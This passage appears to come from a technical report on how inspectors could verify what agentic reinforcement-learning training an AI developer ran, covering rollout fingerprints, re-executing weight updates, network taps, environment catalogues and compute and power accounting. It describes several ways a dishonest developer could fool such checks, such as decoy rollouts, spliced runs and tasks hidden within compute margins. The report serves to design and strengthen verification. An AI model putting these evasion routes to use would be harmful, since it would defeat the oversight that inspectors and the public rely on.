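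The next table gives the measured error rates. AUC measures how well a test separates honest from dishonest cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. "4-bit weights" means that someone ran a copy of the model that stores its numbers less precisely to use fewer computing resources.

| Method | What the checker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The weights and stored fingerprints | No false alarms or misses in its developers' tests of changed models, prompts and precision |
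| Token-DiFR | The weights and the random seed | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights, from 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | The weights and stored fingerprints | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights, from 2 tokens |

TOPLOC's perfect record depends on where the checker sets the threshold. Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold for all models misses small changes in precision, although it detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens once they fitted the test to each model. With one model, the standard score of Token-DiFR, one of their own methods, couldn't reliably detect a slightly higher temperature (a setting that makes word choice more random) when the honest comparison data came from two types of chip. It could when the checker used the same chips and software as the developer, so an inspector should ask for matching hardware.

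These tests changed the model, its precision or its settings by amounts that a dishonest cloud provider might choose. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run may differ less than that, so an inspector trying to tell whether checkpoint 12 or 13 generated a rollout shouldn't assume the same accuracy. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Karvonen and colleagues used in their evaluation, checking 299 honest rollouts would also produce about three false alarms.

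Checks are less accurate when the inspector can only send questions to a running service, such as a grader hosted by another company. *CertClaim* (2026) tests whether a coding-agent service uses the model it claims. In its experiments, earlier methods that caught most substitutions also wrongly flagged 50.9% to 83.3% of honest services. CertClaim wrongly flagged 0% to 7.1%, and it caught every substitution except in one setting, where it caught 80%.

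Another limit of fingerprints, according to Karvonen and colleagues, is that they prove "reconstructability" rather than authenticity. A developer can take text from anywhere, run it through the declared model and save valid fingerprints. Token-DiFR largely avoids this problem because the text itself has to agree with the seed.

Even authentic rollouts can misrepresent a training run. A developer could train Model B on a forbidden shell environment, also have each checkpoint answer arithmetic questions, and log only the arithmetic. The logged environment would replay correctly, the rewards would be right and the fingerprints would match, because the model did write those answers, even though they were never used to update its weights.

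### Re-executing weight updates

To expose decoys, the inspector has to connect the rollouts to the change in the model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. They proposed that developers commit in advance to the random seed used in training. They also proposed testing whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the data that supposedly came just before it, since a model briefly overfits to recent training data. Their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier work.

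Baker and colleagues generalise this into two requirements. A record is *faithful* if running the declared training gives the claimed result, and *unique* if nobody could in practice have produced the record without doing that training. The inspector tests faithfulness by picking random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeating the training between them.

For Model B, the inspector loads the earlier checkpoint, gives the trainer the logged rollouts and rewards, and compares the new weights with the next checkpoint. Baker and colleagues express ordinary training as

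W′ = W + u(g₁, …, gᵢ),

where W is the old weights, W′ the new ones, gᵢ the latest gradient (the direction in which the current batch pushes the weights) and u a simple rule for combining it with earlier gradients. The developer must therefore save the trainer's running totals of past gradients as well as the weights.

In GRPO, the gradient depends on how each reward differs from the average for attempts at the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and there is no penalty for commands, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Decoy rollouts would produce different gradients and therefore different weights. In principle, the same test would detect a trainer subtracting 0.02 for each command instead of the declared 0.01, although rounding differences between chips could hide a change that small.

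Repeating a sample of the weight updates takes little computation. One training run by Li and colleagues took 321 chip-hours, 24 for updating the weights and the rest for running attempts. If 1% of the run's 4,000 updates were false, an inspector would need to repeat about 290, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including a false one. That would take less than two chip-hours. The model was small and the form of training efficient, so the proportions may differ at the largest developers.

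Storage is a bigger burden, because the developer doesn't know which updates the inspector will choose and would have to keep all 4,000 sets of weights. It could instead save every tenth set and let the inspector repeat ten updates at a time. But then a dishonest developer could put the 40 false updates into just 4 of the 400 ten-update stretches. To have the same chance of finding a false update, the inspector would have to repeat just over half the run's updates, which would still take only about 13 chip-hours.

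Uniqueness is harder to establish, because a cheat may construct a record that passes when somebody runs it again. Baker and colleagues list several attacks and matching constraints:

- A cheat could glue together pieces of different runs. Only the seam would fail, and a random sample would probably miss it, so the inspector should apply a cheap test to every piece, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.
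- The trainer's code could read finished weights hidden in the "data" and copy them into the model. The inspector can require separate functions for computing the loss, the gradient and the update, and run each one in isolation.
- A cheat could choose the data, or its order, to steer the model towards weights that it had obtained some other way. The inspector can require an order that neither side controlled.

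The last constraint works when the training data exists before the run. The developer commits to the dataset, both sides contribute to a random seed, and the seed determines the order of the data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its training data during the run. The rollouts for update 501 come from the weights after update 500, so nobody can shuffle them beforehand, and an order shuffled afterwards would not match the run that took place. Baker and colleagues say this rules out a verifiably random order, and suggest checking that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that would help an attacker.

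The list of tasks and the random choices exist in advance, and fixing them could restore part of the protection. INTELLECT-2 assigned tasks to each volunteer with a formula based on the volunteer's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, so a checker could repeat the calculation. Token-DiFR does something similar for the random choice of words. If an inspector supplied the seeds for both tasks and words, the current weights and the environment would almost determine the next rollouts, leaving a cheat little room to design them. The developer could still choose which rollouts to discard, so it would also have to declare its rule for discarding them. The combination would need testing against people trying to defeat it.

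Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints are rules of thumb and have been tested only to a limited extent. They also note that some programs give different results on different hardware, which would make an honest developer's training hard to reproduce. In some experiments, though, random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

### Network taps as an independent record

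Up to this point the inspector has relied on logs that the developer wrote. Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, could provide a record that the developer can't edit. Storing everything isn't realistic, since Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap on the connections between chips or servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in somewhere between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. A tap can instead compute digests of the traffic and leave the storage to the developer. A system for rival states could work as follows:

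1. Taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI chips to the rest of the data centre. These cables carry prompts and replies, and much less traffic than the ones between chips.
2. Each tap computes hashes (digests) of the traffic, signs them, and sends only those to the inspector.
3. The developer keeps the traffic and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes contains. This list is also known as a manifest, but it describes traffic, unlike the manifest of an environment.
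4. The inspector picks stretches at random. The developer loads the original data into a sealed group of computers in its own building.
5. Those computers recompute the hashes, compare the contents with the developer's list, and repeat the model's work where necessary. They send the inspector only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand.

The inspector uses the developer's list only to find the right data and doesn't have to trust it, because the sealed computers test any line the inspector picks.

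An environment entry would fit into that list as an extra field. A line for the shell task might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Hashes | tap 31, 5 November 2026, 14:02:10 to 14:02:11 |
| Content | output of the seventh command |
| Rollout | 8,112 |
| Environment | `web-server-repair` and its composite identity |
| Model | Model B, checkpoint 13 |

With that line, the sealed computers could fetch the declared environment, replay the first seven commands of rollout 8,112, and compare the output with what had passed through the cable.

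Taps could suit agentic training rather well. Environments often run on ordinary computers, separate from the AI chips, so commands leave and outputs return through the taps. For the quiz, the taps would record one question going in and one answer coming out, while for the shell task they could record fifty exchanges. A developer could hide these exchanges by moving the environment inside the tapped group of machines, so the rules would have to specify where environments may run.

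Weight updates are harder to capture because the trainer's chips exchange them over much faster internal connections. Taps there could probably record only random samples, unless the tapped group included the entire training cluster. For the sealed computers to repeat a calculation exactly, the developer would also have to avoid operations whose order depends on timing and log how many requests the chips processed together.

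Both sides also need a procedure for mismatches. A flipped bit, a software fault and a concealed environment can all produce a hash that doesn't match. If the inspector treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but the taps would deter nobody if the developer could blame any mismatch on a fault. The parties could agree on an expected rate of faults and on what the developer must disclose when mismatches exceed it.

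### What an outsider could confirm about an open model

INTELLECT-2 is a useful test case because Prime Intellect published more than most developers and had to check the work of strangers. Volunteers' machines attached TOPLOC fingerprints to their rollouts, and the company's validators checked the fingerprints. Adding them slowed the machines by only about 1%. Jaghouar and colleagues list the model, the tasks, the "verifier environments" and the training framework among the published items, but not the rollouts or the intermediate checkpoints.

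| Check | What an outsider can do with the published items | What else the outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Load the tasks and run the scoring code | Nothing |
| Digests before the run | Compute digests of today's files | Dated digests of the environments from before the run |
| Configurations and logs | Read the rule that assigned tasks | The volunteers' addresses, submission counts and logs |
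| Replay | Score new answers | The original rollouts and fingerprints |
| Re-execution | Run the trainer on new data | Consecutive checkpoints, the trainer's saved state and the batches |

The missing checkpoint records may be hard to recover later. The servers that distributed the weights kept only the latest five checkpoints to save disk space, so an inspector would have to arrange for copies before the run.

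The checks also protected the company from its volunteers. An inspector verifying a declaration would instead have to guard against the developer, which could approve its own false rollouts if it ran the validators. The inspector would therefore have to choose the seeds and either run the validators or draw the samples.

The model answered mathematics problems and programming puzzles in writing. A tool-only rule would probably permit that training, so INTELLECT-2 shows that rollout checks are feasible in a real run, but not how well they would work when a model runs fifty commands in a container.

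Its successor, INTELLECT-3, also has published code and environments, so an outsider can install the environments and run the released model on them. A high score would be weak evidence that the model was trained in them, because training on similar tasks could also produce it. During INTELLECT-3's training, the weights could change in the middle of an attempt, so an inspector would need a log of which checkpoint generated which part of the attempt before checking any fingerprints.

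For either model, an outsider can confirm that the published environments work, but has to take Prime Intellect's word for which versions it used and when. The company could change that for its next run without releasing everything. If it published ten consecutive checkpoints, with the trainer's saved state, the batches and the digests of the environments, anyone with enough chips could replay the rollouts and repeat the updates between those checkpoints.

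## Training code that never enters a registry

INTELLECT-3 is an exception among capable models because anyone can install the environments used to train it. Most developers build or buy their environments privately. Nobody has measured how much agent training takes place outside the public formats, but interviews with people in the industry and developers' technical reports suggest that the great majority does.

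### Who builds environments

Barber and Denain gathered evidence in early 2026 from 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models) and younger laboratories. Nine spoke on calls and nine answered in writing.

Barber and Denain describe a crowded market. Specialist start-ups build environments for coding, computer use or finance. Surge, Mercor, Turing and other firms that used to sell human-labelled data now sell environments too, and their main advantage is staffing big projects quickly. Makers of business software know their own products best, and Barber and Denain think some of them probably help AI developers build environments around those products.

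AI developers also have their own teams building environments, and one founder had recently noticed "substantially more in-housing". Building in-house avoids paying a seller's margin and keeps a developer's training priorities confidential. In some subjects, such as AI research, the developer's staff are also the experts.

Developers who do buy environments often pay extra to be the only customer. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A developer who pays that much to keep environments from rivals seems unlikely to put them on a public hub.

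Eighteen people are too few to establish market shares, but other accounts agree with theirs. Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 sellers in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of these sellers keep their source code closed, work under exclusive contracts and have between one and three customers. When Prime Intellect launched its hub, it complained that large laboratories were putting millions into proprietary environments, according to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*. Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in that argument, but the sellers' own accounts support it.

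### How many environments developers report

Chinese developers have published the most figures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one AI agent that turned bug reports and fixes from GitHub into runnable coding environments, and another that invented environments for general tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai, describes a similar process for software repair. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, gives a figure for its coding agent. MiniMax turned most of its own staff's tasks and workspaces into training environments for its model M2.5.

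Engineers have also described the platforms that run environments. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports what DeepSeek's platform served in one week. The company Moonshot AI used kvcache-ai's platform, *AgentENV*, to train its model Kimi K3 to act as an agent. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's platform.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
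|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 24,667 | coding tasks |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 50,275 | web-search tasks |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 | synthetic environments, with 4,417 general tasks |
| *GLM-5* | over 10,000 | software-engineering environments |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | about 120,000 | environments for the coding agent |
| MiniMax | over 200,000 | "real-world environments" |
| Huang and colleagues | 155,761 | task workspaces in use during one week |
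| kvcache-ai | 1.5 million | container and machine images |
| Yan and colleagues | 24 to 88 | task images in each training run |

The rows use different units, so they can't be used to rank the developers. DeepSeek used its workspaces for both training and testing models. Amazon's platform started 3.1 million sandboxes (isolated places for an agent to work) for 122 training runs in two weeks, but each run reused a set of fewer than a hundred images. Those runs took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection, so developers that use in-house software may still train on public tasks.

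Private collections are much larger than public ones, even allowing generously for loose counting. MiniMax's figure is about fifty times the number of entries on OpenEnv's hub. Academic collections are smaller still. *EnvSched* (2026) lists one with 85 environments and another with 191.

Developers have released mostly infrastructure. Moonshot AI and kvcache-ai published AgentENV on 27 July 2026 together with Kimi K3's weights and training infrastructure, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. AgentENV gives outsiders a way to run a million images but does not include the images. DeepSeek has published some of its storage software, and Amazon plans to release three components of Sandman.

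Model cards, the short documents that accompany a released model, don't supply the missing details either. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* repeats the figure of 200,000 environments but lists the training data's size and collection method as "Undisclosed". For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the evidence comes mainly from people who sell to them or follow the market. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of cloned websites for about $20,000 each.

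### Text, a score and a loop

Common interfaces save programmers work, but reinforcement learning doesn't depend on them. A trainer needs the text that the model read, the text that it wrote and a score. Any program can run the loop between the model and its tools:

```python
text = task
for turn in range(50):
    reply = model(text)
    text = text + reply + run(reply)
train(text, score(text))
```

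Here `run` might execute a shell command, search a database or pass a message to another model, and the trainer works the same way in each case. A real trainer would also record which words the model wrote and the probability it assigned to each, but the trainer still wouldn't need a name, a version number or a manifest.

MiniMax built its training system around this fact. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) draws the boundary of the environment at the point where the model produces text, so that everything else, including the harness, counts as environment. At step *t* the model reads a context *s*ₜ and writes a reply *a*ₜ, and the tools return an observation *o*ₜ. The next context is

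*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ),

where *f* can be any function. The harness may add the new output to the old text, summarise the history or rewrite it entirely. Each pair (*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) becomes one training example, and its credit is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the attempt, minus a baseline. The trainer can calculate all this without knowing *f*.

An agent sends its requests for text to a gateway, much as it would to a commercial model service. The gateway passes them to the model and saves each request with its response. MiniMax's *Forge* explains that this works without altering the agent, even if the agent is a "black box" whose inner workings the trainer can't see. The company trained its OpenCode coding agent this way and has connected hundreds of types of harness.

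*ClawGym II* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, with a proxy in place of the gateway. It starts the agent's additional tools as MCP servers inside a temporary sandbox. The tool side of this kind of training follows a public protocol throughout, but the servers last only as long as the sandbox and would not normally appear in any registry.

### What a list built from formats would miss

Ordinary custom code with no common interface is probably the largest gap. DeepSeek's internal library lets a program create a sandbox, run commands in it and stop it. It offers four types of sandbox, from quick function calls to full virtual machines, and its designers deliberately left the differences visible because the types differ in the resources they need and what they can do. An inspector who searched such code for `reset` and `step` could easily find nothing, even though the programmers weren't trying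 to avoid inspection.

Environments can also be created without going through the component that is supposed to track them. At Amazon, an optional central pool hands out sandboxes and limits their number. If the pool reports certain errors, the training program creates a sandbox directly, and in one experiment 4.3% of gradings used a sandbox created this way. The engineers had added this fallback to keep training going, so a log kept only by the pool would have been incomplete even though no one was being dishonest. Building a separate route to keep one particular environment off a compulsory list would have to be deliberate.

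A single broad entry may cover very different tasks. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of over 2,000 papers, separates an environment, ⟨S, A, P⟩ (states, actions and transitions), from a task, ⟨R, ρ₀, γ, H⟩ (reward, starting states, discount factor and horizon). A developer can give one environment an unlimited number of tasks by changing only the reward.

Under this definition, "Linux machine" correctly names an environment in which one model adds numbers and another learns to break into computers. The entry would also omit the turn limit, because that belongs to the task. Most people who name software choose broad names for convenience. If a developer knew that a rule depended on a certain kind of task and chose a broad name to hide that task, the entry would look the same as one named for convenience.

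Private purchases are also common, and some of the purchased environments use shared protocols. Kourabi and Patel describe tools from a company called HUD that put an existing program in a container and add an MCP server, so the environment has a standard tool list even if only one customer ever sees it. They also note that developers buy a cloned website once and reuse it for later models. A declaration that covered only purchases made for the current model would omit older ones still in use. Someone who knowingly omitted a purchase would be concealing it, but bad bookkeeping could have the same result at a company where many teams buy their own environments.

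Training on a live product is harder to list because there may be no separate environment to name. The starting state is whatever the customer was doing, and the score comes from how the customer responded. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports using feedback from real product use to train role-play. A rule that covers only tool use might well permit this, since role-play is conversation, but the same gateway that trains an existing agent could in principle collect attempts from a product with tools. Barber and Denain mention that the code-editor company Cursor can use its users' data to build training tasks. Companies have commercial reasons to learn from their customers, and a product team could honestly not think of its product as an environment.

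Supervised fine-tuning on recorded attempts is the least visible in a list of environments, because a developer can run an agent once and reuse the transcripts for several later models. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to be more interested in this method than in reinforcement learning, because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to build. Leading developers do it too. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI feeds data from its various programmes back into mid-training, a stage between training on general text and final tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes adding agent data at that stage.

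For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained specialist models with reinforcement learning. It then replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the final model with *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities its teachers would give each word. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes the same sequence with five specialists, including one for software engineering and one for terminal commands.

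A developer could therefore state truthfully that the final stage involved no reinforcement learning, even if the model was distilled from teacher models trained by reinforcement learning in thousands of environments. Developers use distillation to combine several specialist models into one, so its use does not suggest concealment. Giving an inspector only the student model's training record would suggest concealment, unless the form required information only about the final model.

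### Why in-house need not mean unlisted

These gaps all concern public formats, and a private environment can still be on a private list. A developer with many teams, a dozen vendors and a hundred thousand environments has to find, update and start those environments automatically, so it very likely has some kind of catalogue.

The best-documented internal platform for training environments is the one DeepSeek's researchers built. Huang and colleagues write that its purpose is "to track all environments". It also checks their quality and exports them in standard formats for training and testing. AI agents build many of these environments by setting up a sandbox and saving a snapshot of its disk, so a list that relied on people filling in forms would soon be out of date.

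DeepSeek also has a financial reason to keep versions separate. Each of its environments may combine a base image (the operating system and common software), a workspace (the task's files) and toolkits such as the harness. If engineers fused these parts into single images, updating *k* toolkits across *N* workspaces could require *k* × *N* rebuilds. DeepSeek stores the parts as separate layers, so it needs only *k*. For the 102,171 container workspaces in use during the measured week, updating one toolkit they all contained would have required one rebuild instead of more than 100,000. Nobody edits a layer after publication. DeepSeek adopted this design to save work, but it also preserves much of what an inspector would need to identify a version.

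Sandbox requests contain some of the missing fields of a declaration. Huang and colleagues' example request specifies an image, limits on memory and processors, and network rules that allow downloads from Python's package index but not JavaScript's. The platform checks the identity of whoever requests a sandbox and counts running sandboxes by user and by task. All requests from the training machines pass through one service.

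Amazon's engineers had another reason to record settings, because an undeclared one could give a model the wrong reward. When they graded 500 known-good repairs under different conditions, 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. Before grading, Sandman now compares eight settings, including network access, the memory limit and the time zone, with the declared configuration. The training program also requested images by digest in all the runs that Yan and colleagues measured, though none of these measures was intended for regulators.

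There is less evidence about American frontier laboratories. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to use particular sandbox frameworks in most fields and has built a platform for dealing with vendors, because managing so many is a burden. If they are right, Anthropic probably receives most outside environments in a small number of formats. According to the same article, researchers in different teams at Google buy environments for their own programmes. An inspector there might therefore have to combine several catalogues and look for purchases that are in none of them.

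An internal catalogue can also be wrong. Amazon's engineers found that six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. Sandman now allows the label only if it also installs the blocking rules, but settings that nobody declares are still unchecked.

A catalogue also does not necessarily record which model trained on what. DeepSeek's platform is used for both training and testing, and engineers keep the records they need for their own work. DeepSeek used to resume interrupted attempts by replaying a log of commands. Since version 4.1 of its model, the sandbox platform has preserved the state of each attempt, so recovery no longer requires the log. This removed the engineering reason to keep a log that an inspector might have relied on. Sandman keeps no request logs for the program that runs commands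 inside its sandboxes.

So a large developer can probably list its sandboxed environments without starting from scratch, though linking each environment to a model may take extra work. This conclusion rests mainly on two companies' engineering papers. It is weaker for a small team with a folder of scripts, which may have no catalogue because it has never needed one.

### What an adapter can convert

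An adapter can sometimes translate a developer's internal format into a public one. The adapter between verifiers and OpenEnv shows how little work this can take. It starts an OpenEnv server in a sandbox, reads the description of the allowed actions and resets the environment with a seed. If the environment uses MCP, the adapter also fetches the tool list and converts it to the format verifiers uses. It then passes the model's actions to the environment, adds up the rewards and deletes the sandbox.

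The conversion requires only a function that turns observations into messages and a short build file, which a command can generate. The build file specifies the image, network port, start command and interface type. The example in the Verifiers documentation for an environment with `reset` and `step` has fewer than forty lines, most of them for the messages.

The work of adapting environments depends more on the number of interfaces than on the number of environments. If 100,000 coding environments start the same way and return results in the same form, one adapter might serve them all. DeepSeek's standard exports suggest that a large collection can be this uniform. Public projects are also trying to reduce the number of adapters needed. Hugging Face wants OpenEnv to connect environments from verifiers, Harbor and other libraries, so that each library needs a link only to OpenEnv instead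 of to every other library.

But the adapter is only forty lines long because both sides already support the same basic operations. OpenEnv environments can restart from a seed, accept an action and return a reward. A live product can't return a customer to an earlier state. A black-box agent may rewrite its own context in ways the developer hasn't recorded, and an Android phone simulated in a full virtual machine needs more than a small container. DeepSeek's engineers concluded that no single type of sandbox could handle all their work efficiently. For systems like these, someone would have to build the missing functions before writing an adapter, and the adapter's length doesn't indicate how long that would take.

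A converted environment may run without reproducing the original training setup. By default, the verifiers adapter sets no turn limit and adds up the rewards from every step, while the original training may have stopped after fifty turns and scored only the result. Hugging Face observes that frontier laboratories train models and harnesses to fit each other, so an inspector would also need the original harness.

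A developer can describe a system in a public format without making it run in that format. If the internal platform already records an Android environment's name, digests, tools and turn limit, exporting them is a small job, even when moving the environment itself would take months.

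## Looking for environments left off the declaration

A developer with a good internal catalogue can still leave entries out of the copy it gives an inspector. Replaying rollouts and repeating weight updates won't reveal the omission, because those checks start from the entries the developer declared. To find it, the inspector needs evidence from another source, such as the chips, the accounts, the code or the staff.

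### Adding up the chip-hours

*Compute accounting* compares the work a developer has declared with the work its chips could have done. If a cluster had H chip-hours available in some period, the unexplained part is

U = H − D − Σᵢ (Tᵢ / r),

where D is declared work other than agent training (serving customers, for example), Tᵢ is the number of tokens the model produced in environment i, and r is the number of tokens that one chip can generate and learn from in an hour. A small U leaves no room for a large hidden run.

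The imaginary entry for `web-server-repair` shows how little one environment adds to the total. The model made 19,200 attempts at 20,000 tokens each, or 384 million tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements from the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models, that give a realistic r. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens, and the final training stages that included it took 96,561 chip-hours. That makes r roughly 190,000 tokens per chip-hour, so the entry would account for about 2,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so leaving out the entry would change the total by about 0.03%.

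No inspector could measure the total that precisely, mainly because chips rarely work at full speed. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a program achieves, ranges from under 1% to about 90%. Suppose the declared work would take 5 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A developer that reaches 50% finishes in 4 million and has a million hours to spare. If the inspector assumes 50%, an honest developer that manages only 40% has a million hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector assume the developer is efficient and, if necessary, help it become so.

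Reinforcement learning makes this estimate especially uncertain because many of its chips spend time waiting. In the Olmo 3 runs, the trainer's chips sat idle about 75% of the time while other chips produced rollouts. *History Rhymes* (2025) explains one cause: in the usual arrangement, an update can't begin until the longest attempt in the batch has finished. Agents add further delays when their commands take time to run. If an inspector allows for all this waiting, a dishonest developer could use much of the supposedly idle time for undeclared training.

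The accounts also have to cover experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the chip-hours behind Olmo 3 went to development, including failed runs and trials of different settings, rather than to the final runs. For the reinforcement-learning stages, the share was 91–93%. They cite a separate estimate that final runs make up 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies. A declaration that listed only the environments behind a released model would therefore leave most of the chip-hours unexplained, even if every entry were true.

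If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has a second set of records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's use from allocation logs and usage metrics, check it against the hours they billed, and report to the US government twice a year. Providers would also need to share information, since a customer can rent from several. These records would confirm H for rented chips, but a bill for 50,000 chip-hours doesn't show what the customer used them for.

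Electricity meters could help where the developer owns the chips, although they constrain total computation only weakly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from NVIDIA's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's capacity, as measured in the declared number format. Under the tightest extra conditions, which included re-running the declared work while observing how the chips operate, the figure fell to 5.9%.

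### What a 5% margin could hold

A 5% margin of error is therefore optimistic, but it makes a useful example. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the cost of training on one task. They work for Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but their arithmetic is easy to check.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
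|---|---|---|
| Available computing | 10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days | 7,200,000 chip-hours |
| Margin of error | 5% of that | 360,000 chip-hours |
| Value of the margin | at an assumed $2 an hour | $720,000 |
| Tokens for one task | 64 attempts × 500,000 tokens | 32 million tokens |
| Cost of one task, per run | at $15 per million tokens | $480 |
| Tasks that fit in the margin | $720,000 ÷ $480 | 1,500 |

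Every line after the first rests on an assumption, and most of the alternatives raise the answer.

| Assumption | Alternative | Tasks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens per attempt, which was a forecast | 100,000, the average that Erdil and colleagues saw in August 2025 | 7,500 |
| 64 attempts per task | 16 | 6,000 |
| A chip-hour costs $2 | $3, with the token price unchanged | 2,250 |
| A 5% margin | 5.9% | 1,770 |
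| Updating the weights costs nothing extra | Updates and other steps take 13% of the total, their share of the energy for Olmo 3's reasoning model | about 1,300 |
| The developer uses each task in one run | Five runs, counting research | 300 |
| 10,000 chips for a month | 100,000 chips for a year | 182,500 |

The estimate of 1,500 tasks depends most on the price per token. The $15 was the retail price of text from Grok 4, which a developer training its own model doesn't pay. At $2 a chip-hour, $480 buys 240 chip-hours, so the $15 price implies that each chip produces only about 37 tokens a second. The Olmo 3 figures imply about 54, enough for some 2,200 tasks. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) cites speeds of up to about 10,000 tokens a second per chip for customers' requests to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. At that speed, the margin would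 cover about 400,000 tasks. Agents that stop to wait for tools won't get near the top speed, but an efficient developer should do much better than 37, so 1,500 is more likely to be too low than too high.

Whether 1,500 hidden tasks would matter depends on the model and the rule. They would be plenty for a small agent. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their coding agent in 321 chip-hours, with tasks from a pool of fewer than 2,300, so their whole run would fit in the margin more than a thousand times. The final reasoning stages of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would fit more than three times, although those stages trained reasoning rather than tool use.

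For a frontier model, 1,500 tasks would be a small part of the total, given collections as large as Xiaomi's 120,000 coding environments. But they would equal about a third of the general agent tasks used to train DeepSeek-V3.2, and if they all targeted one skill, they might make a noticeable difference to it. No published experiment seems to have measured this in a frontier model. If the rule forbids all agentic training, the hidden tasks break it regardless of their effect.

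Compute accounting also covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 high-end chips draw about as much electricity as 20 American homes, so a site with its own meter should stand out in grid data over time. But 16 such chips could complete a run of 321 chip-hours in less than a day.

### Telling training from inference

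Sensors could narrow the search by showing whether the chips were updating a model's weights. To answer a question, a model runs its calculation forwards once for each token. Training also requires working backwards through the calculation, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward run, and then changing the weights.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings that NVIDIA chips already provide are enough to spot hidden training. They built a classifier to recognise training from nine of these readings, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. The inference jobs included chatbots, speech recognition and image generation, and the remaining jobs included scientific simulation,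 video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Three months later, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took an outside measurement in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables and recorded the current ten million times a second. An inspector could own such a probe, whereas the built-in readings pass through software that the developer controls.

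| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | nine NVIDIA models, at most 8 chips at once | one NVIDIA H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs of 162 workloads | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Detection of the hardest disguised training, when new to the classifier | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
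| Reinforcement learning tested | no | no |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. At that rate, it would flag about 300 of 10,000 chips at any moment even if all of them were only serving customers. An inspector would therefore have to look for chips that are flagged repeatedly.

The last row of the table is the most important for agent training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. *History Rhymes* reports that producing rollouts took 84% of the time for a model trained on code and 91% for one trained on mathematics, and more than 95% when the models could write longer answers. For Olmo 3's largest reasoning model, producing rollouts used 87% of the energy in the final training stages. Morrison and colleagues call this step "functionally identical" to running a model for customers. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement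 Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) says that rollouts use the same software as deployed models, but does not call them ordinary serving.

A perfect detector would therefore classify most of the chips in such a run as doing inference, because only the trainer's chips update weights. In the Olmo 3 runs, those chips were idle most of the time and drew far less power than the others. Gargiulo and Kulp's results transfer even less directly, because the models in their inference recordings only read prompts, while a model in a rollout mostly writes text.

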